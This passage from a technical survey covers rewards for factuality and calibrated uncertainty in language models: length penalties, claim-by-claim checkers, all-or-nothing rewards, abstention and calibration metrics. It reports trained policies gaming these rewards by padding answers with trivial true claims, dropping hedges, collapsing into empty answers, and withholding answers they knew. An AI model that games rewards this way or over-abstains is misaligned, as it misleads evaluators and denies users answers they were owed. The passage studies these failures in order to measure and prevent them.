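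The account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate hedging as the cause. Nobody counted hedges in the policy's answers before and after training. The rise in confidence appeared on trivia questions where the policy was asked for a probability, which made a hedge unnecessary. A more general change in how the policy writes could have produced the same numbers.

The runs without a penalty also fit the account poorly. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B prefers an unhedged answer almost every time, so the reward favored dropping hedges even at λ = 0. Yet the policy's stated confidence didn't rise in those runs. Perhaps 600 steps were too few for the reward model's preference to have an effect without the penalty, or perhaps hedging and stated confidence are only weakly related in the policy.

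The drop in accuracy is even harder to explain by a loss of hedges, since a right answer stays right without "I'm not sure, but". MMLU accuracy held, which suggests the policy hadn't lost its knowledge. But MMLU needs only a single letter, so it wouldn't detect a change that affects written answers. The policy might, for example, have learned to refuse more often, and the judge would have marked a refusal wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They think an increase unlikely, partly because the judge compared each answer with the reference, but a refusal would fail that comparison and so lower accuracy.

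They propose testing their account directly by checking whether, with length held constant, the reward model's scores depend more on stated confidence in the penalised policy's answers. Counting hedges and refusals would also help, as would repeating the experiment with other models, since all twelve runs used the same policy, reward model and training prompts. The starting model was already badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 56%, so a better-calibrated model might react differently.

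### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

A developer would normally check a corrected reward model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can tell whether a correction will help or harm the policy. Their argument uses a reward model that simply adds up three traits of an answer:

score = length + confidence + quality

Only quality matters to the user. The developer removes length from the score and trains a policy with the usual KL penalty. Compared with training on the uncorrected score, the policy's averages change by

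change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) ÷ β

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) ÷ β

where both correlations are those among the starting policy's answers, and each trait has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows four starting policies, with β = 1. In the second and third, longer answers are less confident, as they would be if the extra words were hedges.

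| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so any result computed from these alone is also the same, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer. Whether the correction removes padding or hedges depends on which of them the starting policy's long answers contain.

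This example also suggests that the rise in confidence can be explained without pressure moving from one trait to another. The formula for the change in confidence doesn't include the weight that the reward model gives to confidence. If that weight were zero, confidence would still rise by 0.5 in the second and third rows, because shorter answers from those policies are more confident. The training runs can't show whether confidence rose as this kind of side effect or because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward confidence. The remedy depends on the cause, since removing the reward model's bias against hedges would prevent only the exploitation.

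The proof applies only when the benchmark answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If the developer instead samples answers from the starting policy and knows β, weighting each one by e^(score ÷ β) gives an estimate of what the trained policy will write. But this works only if training doesn't move the policy far. With β at 0.02, an answer that scores one point higher gets e^50 times the weight, so the estimate would depend on only a handful of samples.

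The safer check is to train a policy, or at least have the reward model pick the best of many sampled answers, and then measure the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, stated confidence and sycophancy along with correctness for at least two different starting models. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models. None reported enough to rule out a harmful side effect, and none measured the trained policy's confidence.

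### Other ways to control length

A fixed penalty per token doesn't account for how much a particular reward model favours length. Two other methods estimate this preference and then correct for it. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve of reward against length over many answers and subtract it from the scores. Fein and colleagues remove a direction for length from the reward model's activations, as they did for hedges.

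Lamparth and colleagues compared the two methods on five reward models. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers, and each reward model chose the best one. The chat prompts came from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models, and the math problems came from GSM8K. The correlations in the table are averages of absolute values.

| Measure | No correction | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
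|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward and length within a prompt, chat | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The same, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answers, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Choosing an answer means comparing replies to the same prompt, and among those replies the correlation between length and reward grew slightly after the researchers subtracted the curve. For most of the newer reward models it also changed sign in chat, so they now favoured shorter answers. When answers from all the chat prompts were pooled, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so a developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have thought the bias was gone.

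Removing the direction worked better on average, although almost all of its gain in mathematics came from the old OpenAssistant model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. In chat, it improved the chosen answers for four reward models but made them worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already slightly favoured short answers. These tests didn't measure how confident the chosen answers were, so they don't show whether either method avoids the overconfidence seen with the fixed penalty.

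Where a program can check answers, a developer can also penalise length only when the answer is right:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × s)

Here correctness is 1 or 0, s runs from 0 to 1 and rises with an answer's length relative to the other right answers in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer gets zero reward at any length, so the policy can't gain by replacing a long right answer with a short wrong one or a quick refusal. This removes one risk of the fixed penalty, but training can still remove hedges. A hedge lowers a right answer's reward by making it longer and leaves a wrong answer's reward at zero, so b is zero and hedging never increases the reward.

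Training Qwen3-4B with this reward on mathematics problems had mixed side effects. The model kept its accuracy on a hard mathematics contest while writing much less. It also became more likely to acknowledge in its reasoning that a hint in the prompt had determined its answer. But its accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%, partly because it sometimes skimmed whole paragraphs instead of checking each word. Its responses to 100 ordinary chat prompts, graded by a model, showed no clear change in how often it confidently made things up. These trials mostly shortened reasoning and did not measure stated confidence, so they don't contradict the results on trivia questions.

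A reward for calibrated confidence should be easier to combine with a length penalty than a reward for hedging. With the Brier penalty described earlier, stating 60% on the Tartu question earns 0.16 points more on average than stating 100%. A length penalty doesn't change that difference, because both statements have the same number of tokens. However, the penalty per token would have to be far smaller than in the UltraFeedback runs, because a right answer earns at most 1 point. At λ = 8, a five-token statement of confidence would lower the reward by 0.4 points, and the policy would score higher by leaving it out if it could. The program would need to require the statement or exclude it from the token count.

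## Removing false claims from long answers while keeping the true ones

A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for a true sentence as for a false one of the same length. To cut only the false sentences, training needs a scorer that checks each claim separately and a reward that encourages the policy to keep the claims that pass.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split a biography into short statements with one fact each, then checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) covers other subjects. It extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

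Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, define the usual scores. If an answer makes T claims and the checker finds support for S of them,

precision = S ÷ T

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in answers to the same test, which is somewhat arbitrary. Here are four hypothetical answers to a question about the University of Tartu, scored with K = 20.

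| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The University of Tartu is in Estonia." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| A short history with a few errors | 12 | 15 | 80% | 0.69 |
| A long history with many errors | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.67 |
| The short history plus 40 true facts about Estonia | 52 | 55 | 95% | 0.97 |

The one-line answer ranks first by precision alone. Ranking only by the number of supported claims puts the padded answer first, and puts the long history above the short one even though the long one has 20 errors and the short one has three. The padded answer also ranks first by F1@20, because none of these scores depends on whether a claim is relevant to the request.

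Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision, the share of its claims that are true, only if the new claim is more likely to be true than the existing ones are on average. A policy rewarded for precision can therefore increase its expected reward by dropping its least certain claim, then the next, until only the safest is left. It can also add claims that are easy to get right, which lowers the share of false claims without removing any.

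A fixed reward for each true claim and a fixed penalty for each false one set a threshold instead, as a fixed penalty for wrong answers does. If a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, the policy should drop claims that are less than 60% likely to be true and keep the rest, which would put the year 1632 exactly at the threshold.

### Preference pairs built from claim scores

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned claim scores into training data without human labels. They had a Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography's precision with FActScore. In every pair with different scores, they marked the more precise biography as preferred, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

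A second version needed no reference texts. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the base model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. If 12 of the 20 answers gave the same year for the opening of the University of Tartu, a claim about the opening would score 60% whether it gave the year as 1632 or 1802, because the score measures only how consistently the model answers. This teaches the policy to write about topics on which it gives consistent answers.

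The table shows average claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Preferring precision did not make the policy write nearly empty answers here. One likely reason is that all the pairs came from a fixed set of short paragraphs, so training never compared a full biography with a nearly empty one. Training on consistency scores removed about as many errors from biographies as training on scores based on Wikipedia, which suggests that the model already had a usable signal of its own uncertainty.

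FActScore supplied both the training signal and the main test, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check a sample of Llama 1's answers. These checkers found that precision on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, compared with 67% to 92% by FActScore. The FActScore figures were too high both times, but the improvement was about the same size.

### A reward model that errs on the low side

DPO learns from answers that the model wrote before training. Reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, and FActScore was too slow and expensive for that. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a reward model to predict the FActScore result, with 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

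This reward model scores answers without any reference documents, so its scores on unfamiliar facts are guesses. Kang and colleagues found that these guesses follow the labels of the unfamiliar examples in the training data. On a trivia set, the reward model tended to score new unfamiliar answers as right if all the unfamiliar answers in training were right, and as wrong if they were all wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that true claims score 2 points, false claims score −3, and 80% of the unfamiliar claims in the training data are true. A reward model that can't tell which ones are true does best by predicting 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1 point for each. If only 30% of the unfamiliar claims that the policy makes up are true, they are actually worth −1.5 points each on average, but the policy still earns reward by adding more. If the reward model's predictions are too low instead, the policy leaves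 out some true claims, which does less damage.

To make the reward model guess low, Kang and colleagues changed where its training examples came from:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries.
2. They sampled answers from it and had FActScore label them.
3. They trained a reward model on these answers, starting from the same Llama 2 7B.

The model writing the answers and the reward model have the same gaps in knowledge, so where the reward model has to guess, the answers are mostly made up and their labels are low. For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which can state facts that Llama 2 hasn't learned. This standard model greatly overestimated the reward for answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative reward model did not.

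| Share of facts that are true | Fine-tuning only | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two PPO policies wrote about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from making fewer false claims. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the fine-tuned model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, with some errors. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

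This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of guessing low. The conservative reward model was also trained on text much closer to what the policy writes, which could itself make its scores more accurate. Training a reward model on Llama's answers without the low labels on unfamiliar claims would have separated the two explanations.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A faster checker makes it possible to do without the learned reward model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, on a large cluster. They could then score every answer during GRPO with

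reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, adjusted so that an answer without claims scores 0. An answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5, while one with ten claims, all true, scores 0.91. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was first fine-tuned to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question.

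The table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
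| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the fourth row, the main result, precision is 23.1 points above the original model's and answers contain 23% more supported claims. The detail term has zero weight in that run, so the extra detail was not directly rewarded.

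Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers either, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that it can. The policy seems to have raised precision by adding general statements that are almost certainly true. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then added many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward made this worse, raising precision to 74.5% while the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

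DPO trained on pairs of similar-length answers, chosen for precision, reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main run. But its win rate was only 37.8%, so the online reward mainly improved usefulness rather than precision. The answers still contained nearly 11 unsupported claims on average. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for checking in training and in the final test, but both followed VeriScore's method, and no people checked the results.

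In their reproduction, Amatya and colleagues got much smaller effects. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on a set of general questions, and the number of supported claims fell in both cases. They ran a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added weights, so their results are weak evidence against the full method.

Their criticism of the score itself applies at any scale. In 36% of the biographies from their trained policy, the checker gave credit for supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method they tested that wrote long answers, so VeriScore precision partly measures how many easy true claims an answer contains.

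### Rewarding only answers that nothing contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed partial credit altogether. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), works as follows:

1. Before training, collect up to ten web pages for each question.
2. When the policy answers, retrieve the eight passages most similar to its answer.
3. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, look for contradictions between the passages and the whole answer.
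4. Give 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

Padding an answer with true sentences no longer helps, because a true sentence about immigration law can't make up for a false one about Leon Wildes. Doubtful claims also lower an answer's chance of passing much more than safe ones do. Suppose an answer has nine claims that each have a 98% chance of passing and one with a 60% chance, all independent. The whole answer passes 50% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful claim raises this to 83%, while leaving out a safe one raises it only to 51%.

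But any claim might be false, so the reward alone is highest for an answer that makes no claims. The KL penalty has to prevent this. In one set of runs, the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers with a penalty of β = 0.001 but not with β = 0.003. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without losing quality, so the right setting seems to depend on the model.

In that run, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Training therefore removed about 16 false claims per biography and 0.2 correct ones. Across all biographies, 29% of the claims were correct before training and 63% afterwards. Chen, Asai and colleagues report lower precision in their main results, 24% before and 54% after, probably because they average the precision of each biography instead of pooling the claims.

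The check is more lenient than VeriScore in that it passes claims the retrieved passages don't mention, so an invented detail about an obscure person can earn full reward. But under a stricter rule, a single true claim missing from the passages would reduce the whole reward to zero. The final test required support for each claim, so the higher precision doesn't come from this leniency.

### Abstention on short questions

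The policy also learned to abstain from training with the same reward, although the training prompts were ordinary chat requests. "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. The table shows Qwen3-8B's replies when prompted to say "I don't know" if unsure. PopQA's questions are about facts that are often obscure, and GPQA's are difficult multiple-choice science questions. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

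| Test | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| | After | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 1% | 50% |
| | After | 44% | 28% | 28% |

For every 100 extra abstentions, the policy lost about 5 correct answers on PopQA and about 17 on GPQA. Abstaining at random would have lost over 20 on PopQA and nearly 50 on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, the policy's accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so it still had the knowledge behind the answers it withheld.

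The reward doesn't set this balance. With a = 1 for abstaining and L = 0 for a wrong answer, the earlier formula for the confidence threshold, (a + L) ÷ (1 + L), gives 100%, so a policy that followed the reward alone would abstain on anything it wasn't certain of. The KL penalty kept the model answering, as did a rule that stopped training when the score on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10%. Training for longer with the same reward could produce a model that abstains much more often.

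### Which design keeps answers useful?

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The last column shows the AlpacaEval score, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's.

| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
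| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward removed similar shares of the false claims. Binary RAR did clearly better on short questions and on AlpacaEval. But the VeriScore reward, as Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, had no relevance term. In the Llama experiments, the model lost to the original without that term and won with it. The comparison therefore favours Binary RAR over a plain claim score, but doesn't show how it would do against a reward that combines precision and relevance.

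The stopping rule also protects Binary RAR's scores on general tests, because the team used those tests to decide when to stop. The VeriScore policy ended 23% below the original model on AlpacaEval, so the rule evidently did not keep it within the same limit.

Other experiments are less favourable to all-or-nothing rewards. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an answer 1 point only if it contained no unsupported or contradicted sentences. To see what answers left out, they had two language models write a checklist of the required and optional points of a good answer to each question. They trained policies that differed only in their reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

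| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences | Creative writing, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% |
| All-or-nothing support | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 11% |
| The same, plus detail and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 38% |

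With an all-or-nothing reward for support, the policy wrote more error-free answers but covered less of what users asked for. It also got worse at creative writing, which the reward was not meant to change. The losses were larger in a second model, an 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whose checklist coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.16.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the biography results. Wang and colleagues required every sentence to be supported, not just uncontradicted, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to leave things out. The two teams also measured different things. A biography can keep nearly nine correct claims and still lose the one the reader wanted, and only a checklist would detect that.

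The reward in the fourth row is 0.5 if every sentence has support, plus 0.4 × checklist coverage, plus 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Leaving out the judge's 0.1, an empty but safe answer scores 0.5. An answer that covers all the required points and none of the optional ones scores 0.32, plus 0.5 if every sentence has support. On average, it beats the empty answer if its chance of full support is above 36%, whereas it could never do so under the support reward alone. Training with this reward improved both models in support, coverage and creative writing, though the Llama model's creative writing score rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The gain in coverage is the least surprising, because checklist coverage was both part of the reward and one of the tests.

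### Is leaving a claim out honest?

A policy that drops a doubtful date makes fewer claims it can't support. This makes it somewhat more honest, but the reader doesn't learn that the date was in doubt. If a history of the University of Tartu omits the opening year, the reader can't tell whether the policy was uncertain about the year or left it out as unimportant.

Omissions matter most when a reader assumes the answer is complete. If someone asks for a drug's side effects and the model leaves one out because it assigns it only a 60% probability, the list may mislead even though every side effect on it is correct. Omissions matter less in a short biography, because few readers expect it to include every fact.

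Omitting claims also doesn't help readers spot the errors that remain. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, readers took claims stated without hedging as nearly certain. If we count each claim in the Binary RAR biographies as stated with 100% confidence, ECE falls from 0.71 to 0.37, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the five false claims are stated with the same confidence as the eight or nine true ones.

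Chen, Asai and colleagues note that the trained policy's long answers sometimes expressed uncertainty about a person or fact. Their reward does not penalise this, since "I don't know when it opened" contradicts nothing, but leaving the subject out gets the same reward. The reward based on a reader's forecasts, described earlier, would be higher for "probably 1632" than for leaving the date out.

A less specific answer can convey part of what the policy knows. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) rewards short answers by how specific they are. The most specific correct answer earns 1, the next level 0.71 and the one after 0.58, while abstaining earns 0 and a mistake earns −1. If "1632" has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.20 on average. If the policy is 80% sure of the century, "in the 17th century" earns 0.37 on average, so the policy should give the century. The reader gets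 a true statement with about the right precision, but can't tell that the policy had a particular year in mind.

Another option is to let readers choose how precise an answer must be. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to write biographies at a precision set in the prompt. For each training example, they removed the claims the model was least confident in until the rest met the target. When the prompt set the target at 100%, the share of biographies with no errors rose from 0% to 23.6%. More than three quarters still contained at least one false claim, which readers might have trusted more because they had asked for complete accuracy.

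*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) shows the model's doubt by attaching a confidence score to each claim. Its reward adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed amount ε for every claim, right or wrong, so including a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above ε. Training applies this reward only to the words of the claims, so that it doesn't disturb the confidence scores, which the policy learned to calibrate in an earlier stage. With ε at 0.5, the year 1632 would stay in the answer with "60%" beside it, and the reader could decide whether to look it up.

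## Judging whether the trained model is more honest

A developer who has trained a policy with any of these rewards still has to find out whether its expressions of doubt are more useful to readers than before. One number can't settle this, because a policy can improve on any single measure without giving readers a better idea of which answers are guesses. A fuller comparison of the policy before and after training has six steps:

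1. Give both versions the same questions in the same words, and grade the answers they write themselves.
2. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.
3. After each abstention, ask for a best guess.
4. Ask for a confidence score with every answer, and compute both ECE and AUROC.
5. On ordinary requests, measure how long the answers are and how often they contain hedges.
6. Repeat the tests on unfamiliar subjects and with differently worded prompts.

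Step 1 matters because tests on prewritten answers can miss side effects of training, such as the rise in confidence that came with a length penalty. The table shows how each of the other measures can be misleading.

| Measure | How a policy can improve it without becoming more honest | What reveals this |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess at every question | The number of wrong answers |
| Share of answers that are wrong | Answer only the easiest questions | Best guesses after abstentions |
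| ECE | State its average accuracy every time | AUROC |
| AUROC | State 99% for right answers and 98% for wrong ones | ECE |
| Hedge rate | Hedge every answer | Accuracy with and without a hedge |
| Length | Drop hedges along with padding | Hedge rate and stated confidence |

The earlier policy that wrote "60%" beside every answer had a perfect ECE but an AUROC of only 0.5, and the reverse can happen too. Suppose another policy, also right 60% of the time, states 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.39, and readers would think all its answers were nearly certain to be right.

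ECE and AUROC also need to cover the same questions before and after training. If a policy learns to abstain whenever it would have stated a confidence below 50%, the remaining answers all have fairly high confidence, and the wrong answers that were easiest to spot are gone. AUROC may then fall even though the policy judges its own answers as well as before. Including the best guesses from step 3 avoids this problem.

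### Two models on 100 questions

Suppose model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. Model B answers 70, gets 55 right and says "I don't know" to the other 30. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. The last four columns show the total score at different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
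| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 52 | 20 | −60 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 52 | 40 | 10 |

Model A has five more right answers than B and 25 more wrong ones, so if a right answer earns one point, they tie when a wrong answer loses 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 points. A scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and B scores higher if it is larger. Few readers looking up a drug dose would set the penalty as low as 0.2, yet A ranks first on a test that reports only accuracy. A real comparison would need many more questions, because a lead of five answers out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

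### Why benchmarks favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks don't penalize errors, and that this is a major reason why models still make things up. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining.

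The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing in a test just as it does in a reward. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies out of 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer model A.

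Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer will lose t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is the earlier abstention threshold formula solved for the penalty. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula). A tester can then ask the same questions at several targets and check whether the model answers less often, and more accurately, as the target rises. They call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

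Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring of the main benchmarks has to change, because if developers only added a few tests for made-up facts, a model that abstains honestly would still score worse than one that guesses on all the other tests. Giving models a search engine would not remove the problem either, since guessing still improves a model's expected score when a search finds nothing useful. They accept that any particular confidence target is somewhat arbitrary, but think that grading is fair if the instructions state the target. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, because some errors matter more than others and a model can express doubt by hedging or leaving out details.

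The weakest part of the argument is the step from benchmarks to training. Kalai and colleagues show what a test-taker should do under right-or-wrong scoring, but they don't measure how much benchmark scores influence what developers train. The experiments described earlier, in which right-or-wrong rewards removed almost all abstention, support their argument as it applies to rewards. But a benchmark changes a model only indirectly, when developers choose rewards or model versions to do well on it.

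Stating a penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues prompted almost never abstained, however large the penalty. Right-or-wrong scoring would not have exposed this failure, which is a reason to use tests that state a penalty. But a model could learn to take account of a penalty stated in the prompt and still guess when an ordinary user doesn't mention one.

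Accuracy without a penalty is also still useful for measuring how many questions a model can answer correctly. Model B may have given 55 right answers because it can answer fewer questions correctly than Model A, or because it can answer more but abstains on some of them, and a penalised score doesn't separate the two.

### Whether the model abstains on the right questions

Asking for a best guess after each abstention shows whether the model would have answered correctly. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these guesses to calculate two shares, both of which count the guesses as answers. The first is the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld by abstaining. The second is the share of all right answers that it gave without abstaining first. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1 for perfect abstention and 0 for abstention at random.

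Here are two possible versions of model B. They have identical results until the tester asks for the 30 missing answers.

| Model B's 30 best guesses | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 25 wrong | 25 of 40 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) | 0.54 |
| 20 right, 10 wrong | 10 of 25 (40%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 0.13 |

The first version would get as many questions right as model A if it answered all of them, and it mostly declines the ones it would get wrong. The second would get more right than A, but it declines 20 questions it would get right along with 10 it would get wrong.

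Zong and colleagues compared ways of prompting models, without training them, on PopQA's questions about obscure facts. When they asked GPT-5 mini for plain answers, it answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. The table shows three ways to make it more selective. In the second row, a program ranks the answers by stated confidence and shows only the top 56%. I-CALM, in the third row, is a longer prompt that includes a request for a confidence score, payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and principles such as telling the truth.

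| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |

The simple "I don't know" prompt gave the lowest share of wrong answers, but it also made the model withhold more than half of the right ones. With the same kind of prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of the questions. A developer who claims that training made a policy more honest should therefore also show how the untrained policy performs with a prompt alone.

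The score gives equal weight to the two shares, so it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. It also depends on the second prompt. A model may put less effort into a guess it has just declined to give, which would make its abstentions look more justified than they were.

*Alignment for Honesty* introduced similar measures in 2023, using the model's answers before training to decide what it knows:

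- *Prudence* covers questions that the old version didn't answer correctly and the new version doesn't either. It is the share on which the new version abstains.
- *Over-conservativeness* covers questions that the old version got right. It is the share on which the new version abstains.
- The *honesty score* is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

A policy that always answers and one that always abstains both get an honesty score of 50%. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 13B with several methods, none of which used reinforcement learning. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions to see which questions the model knew the answer to. The table shows results on new TriviaQA questions.

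| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Known questions answered, unknown ones declined | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with a confidence phrase before answers | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples used, wrong ones replaced by "I don't know" | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

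The last method has the highest honesty score, but the score doesn't reflect how many questions each of its components affects. Before training, the model got 74 of every 100 questions right and 26 wrong, so one point of over-conservativeness affects nearly three times as many questions as one point of prudence. By a rough count, compared with the method that used confidence phrases, the last method declined about four more questions per 100 that the model used to get right and removed about two more wrong answers. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, that loss outweighs the gain.

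The honesty score also doesn't measure lost knowledge. If training makes a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right, over-conservativeness doesn't rise, because the model hasn't abstained. The team therefore reports accuracy separately.

### Replies that express doubt and still answer

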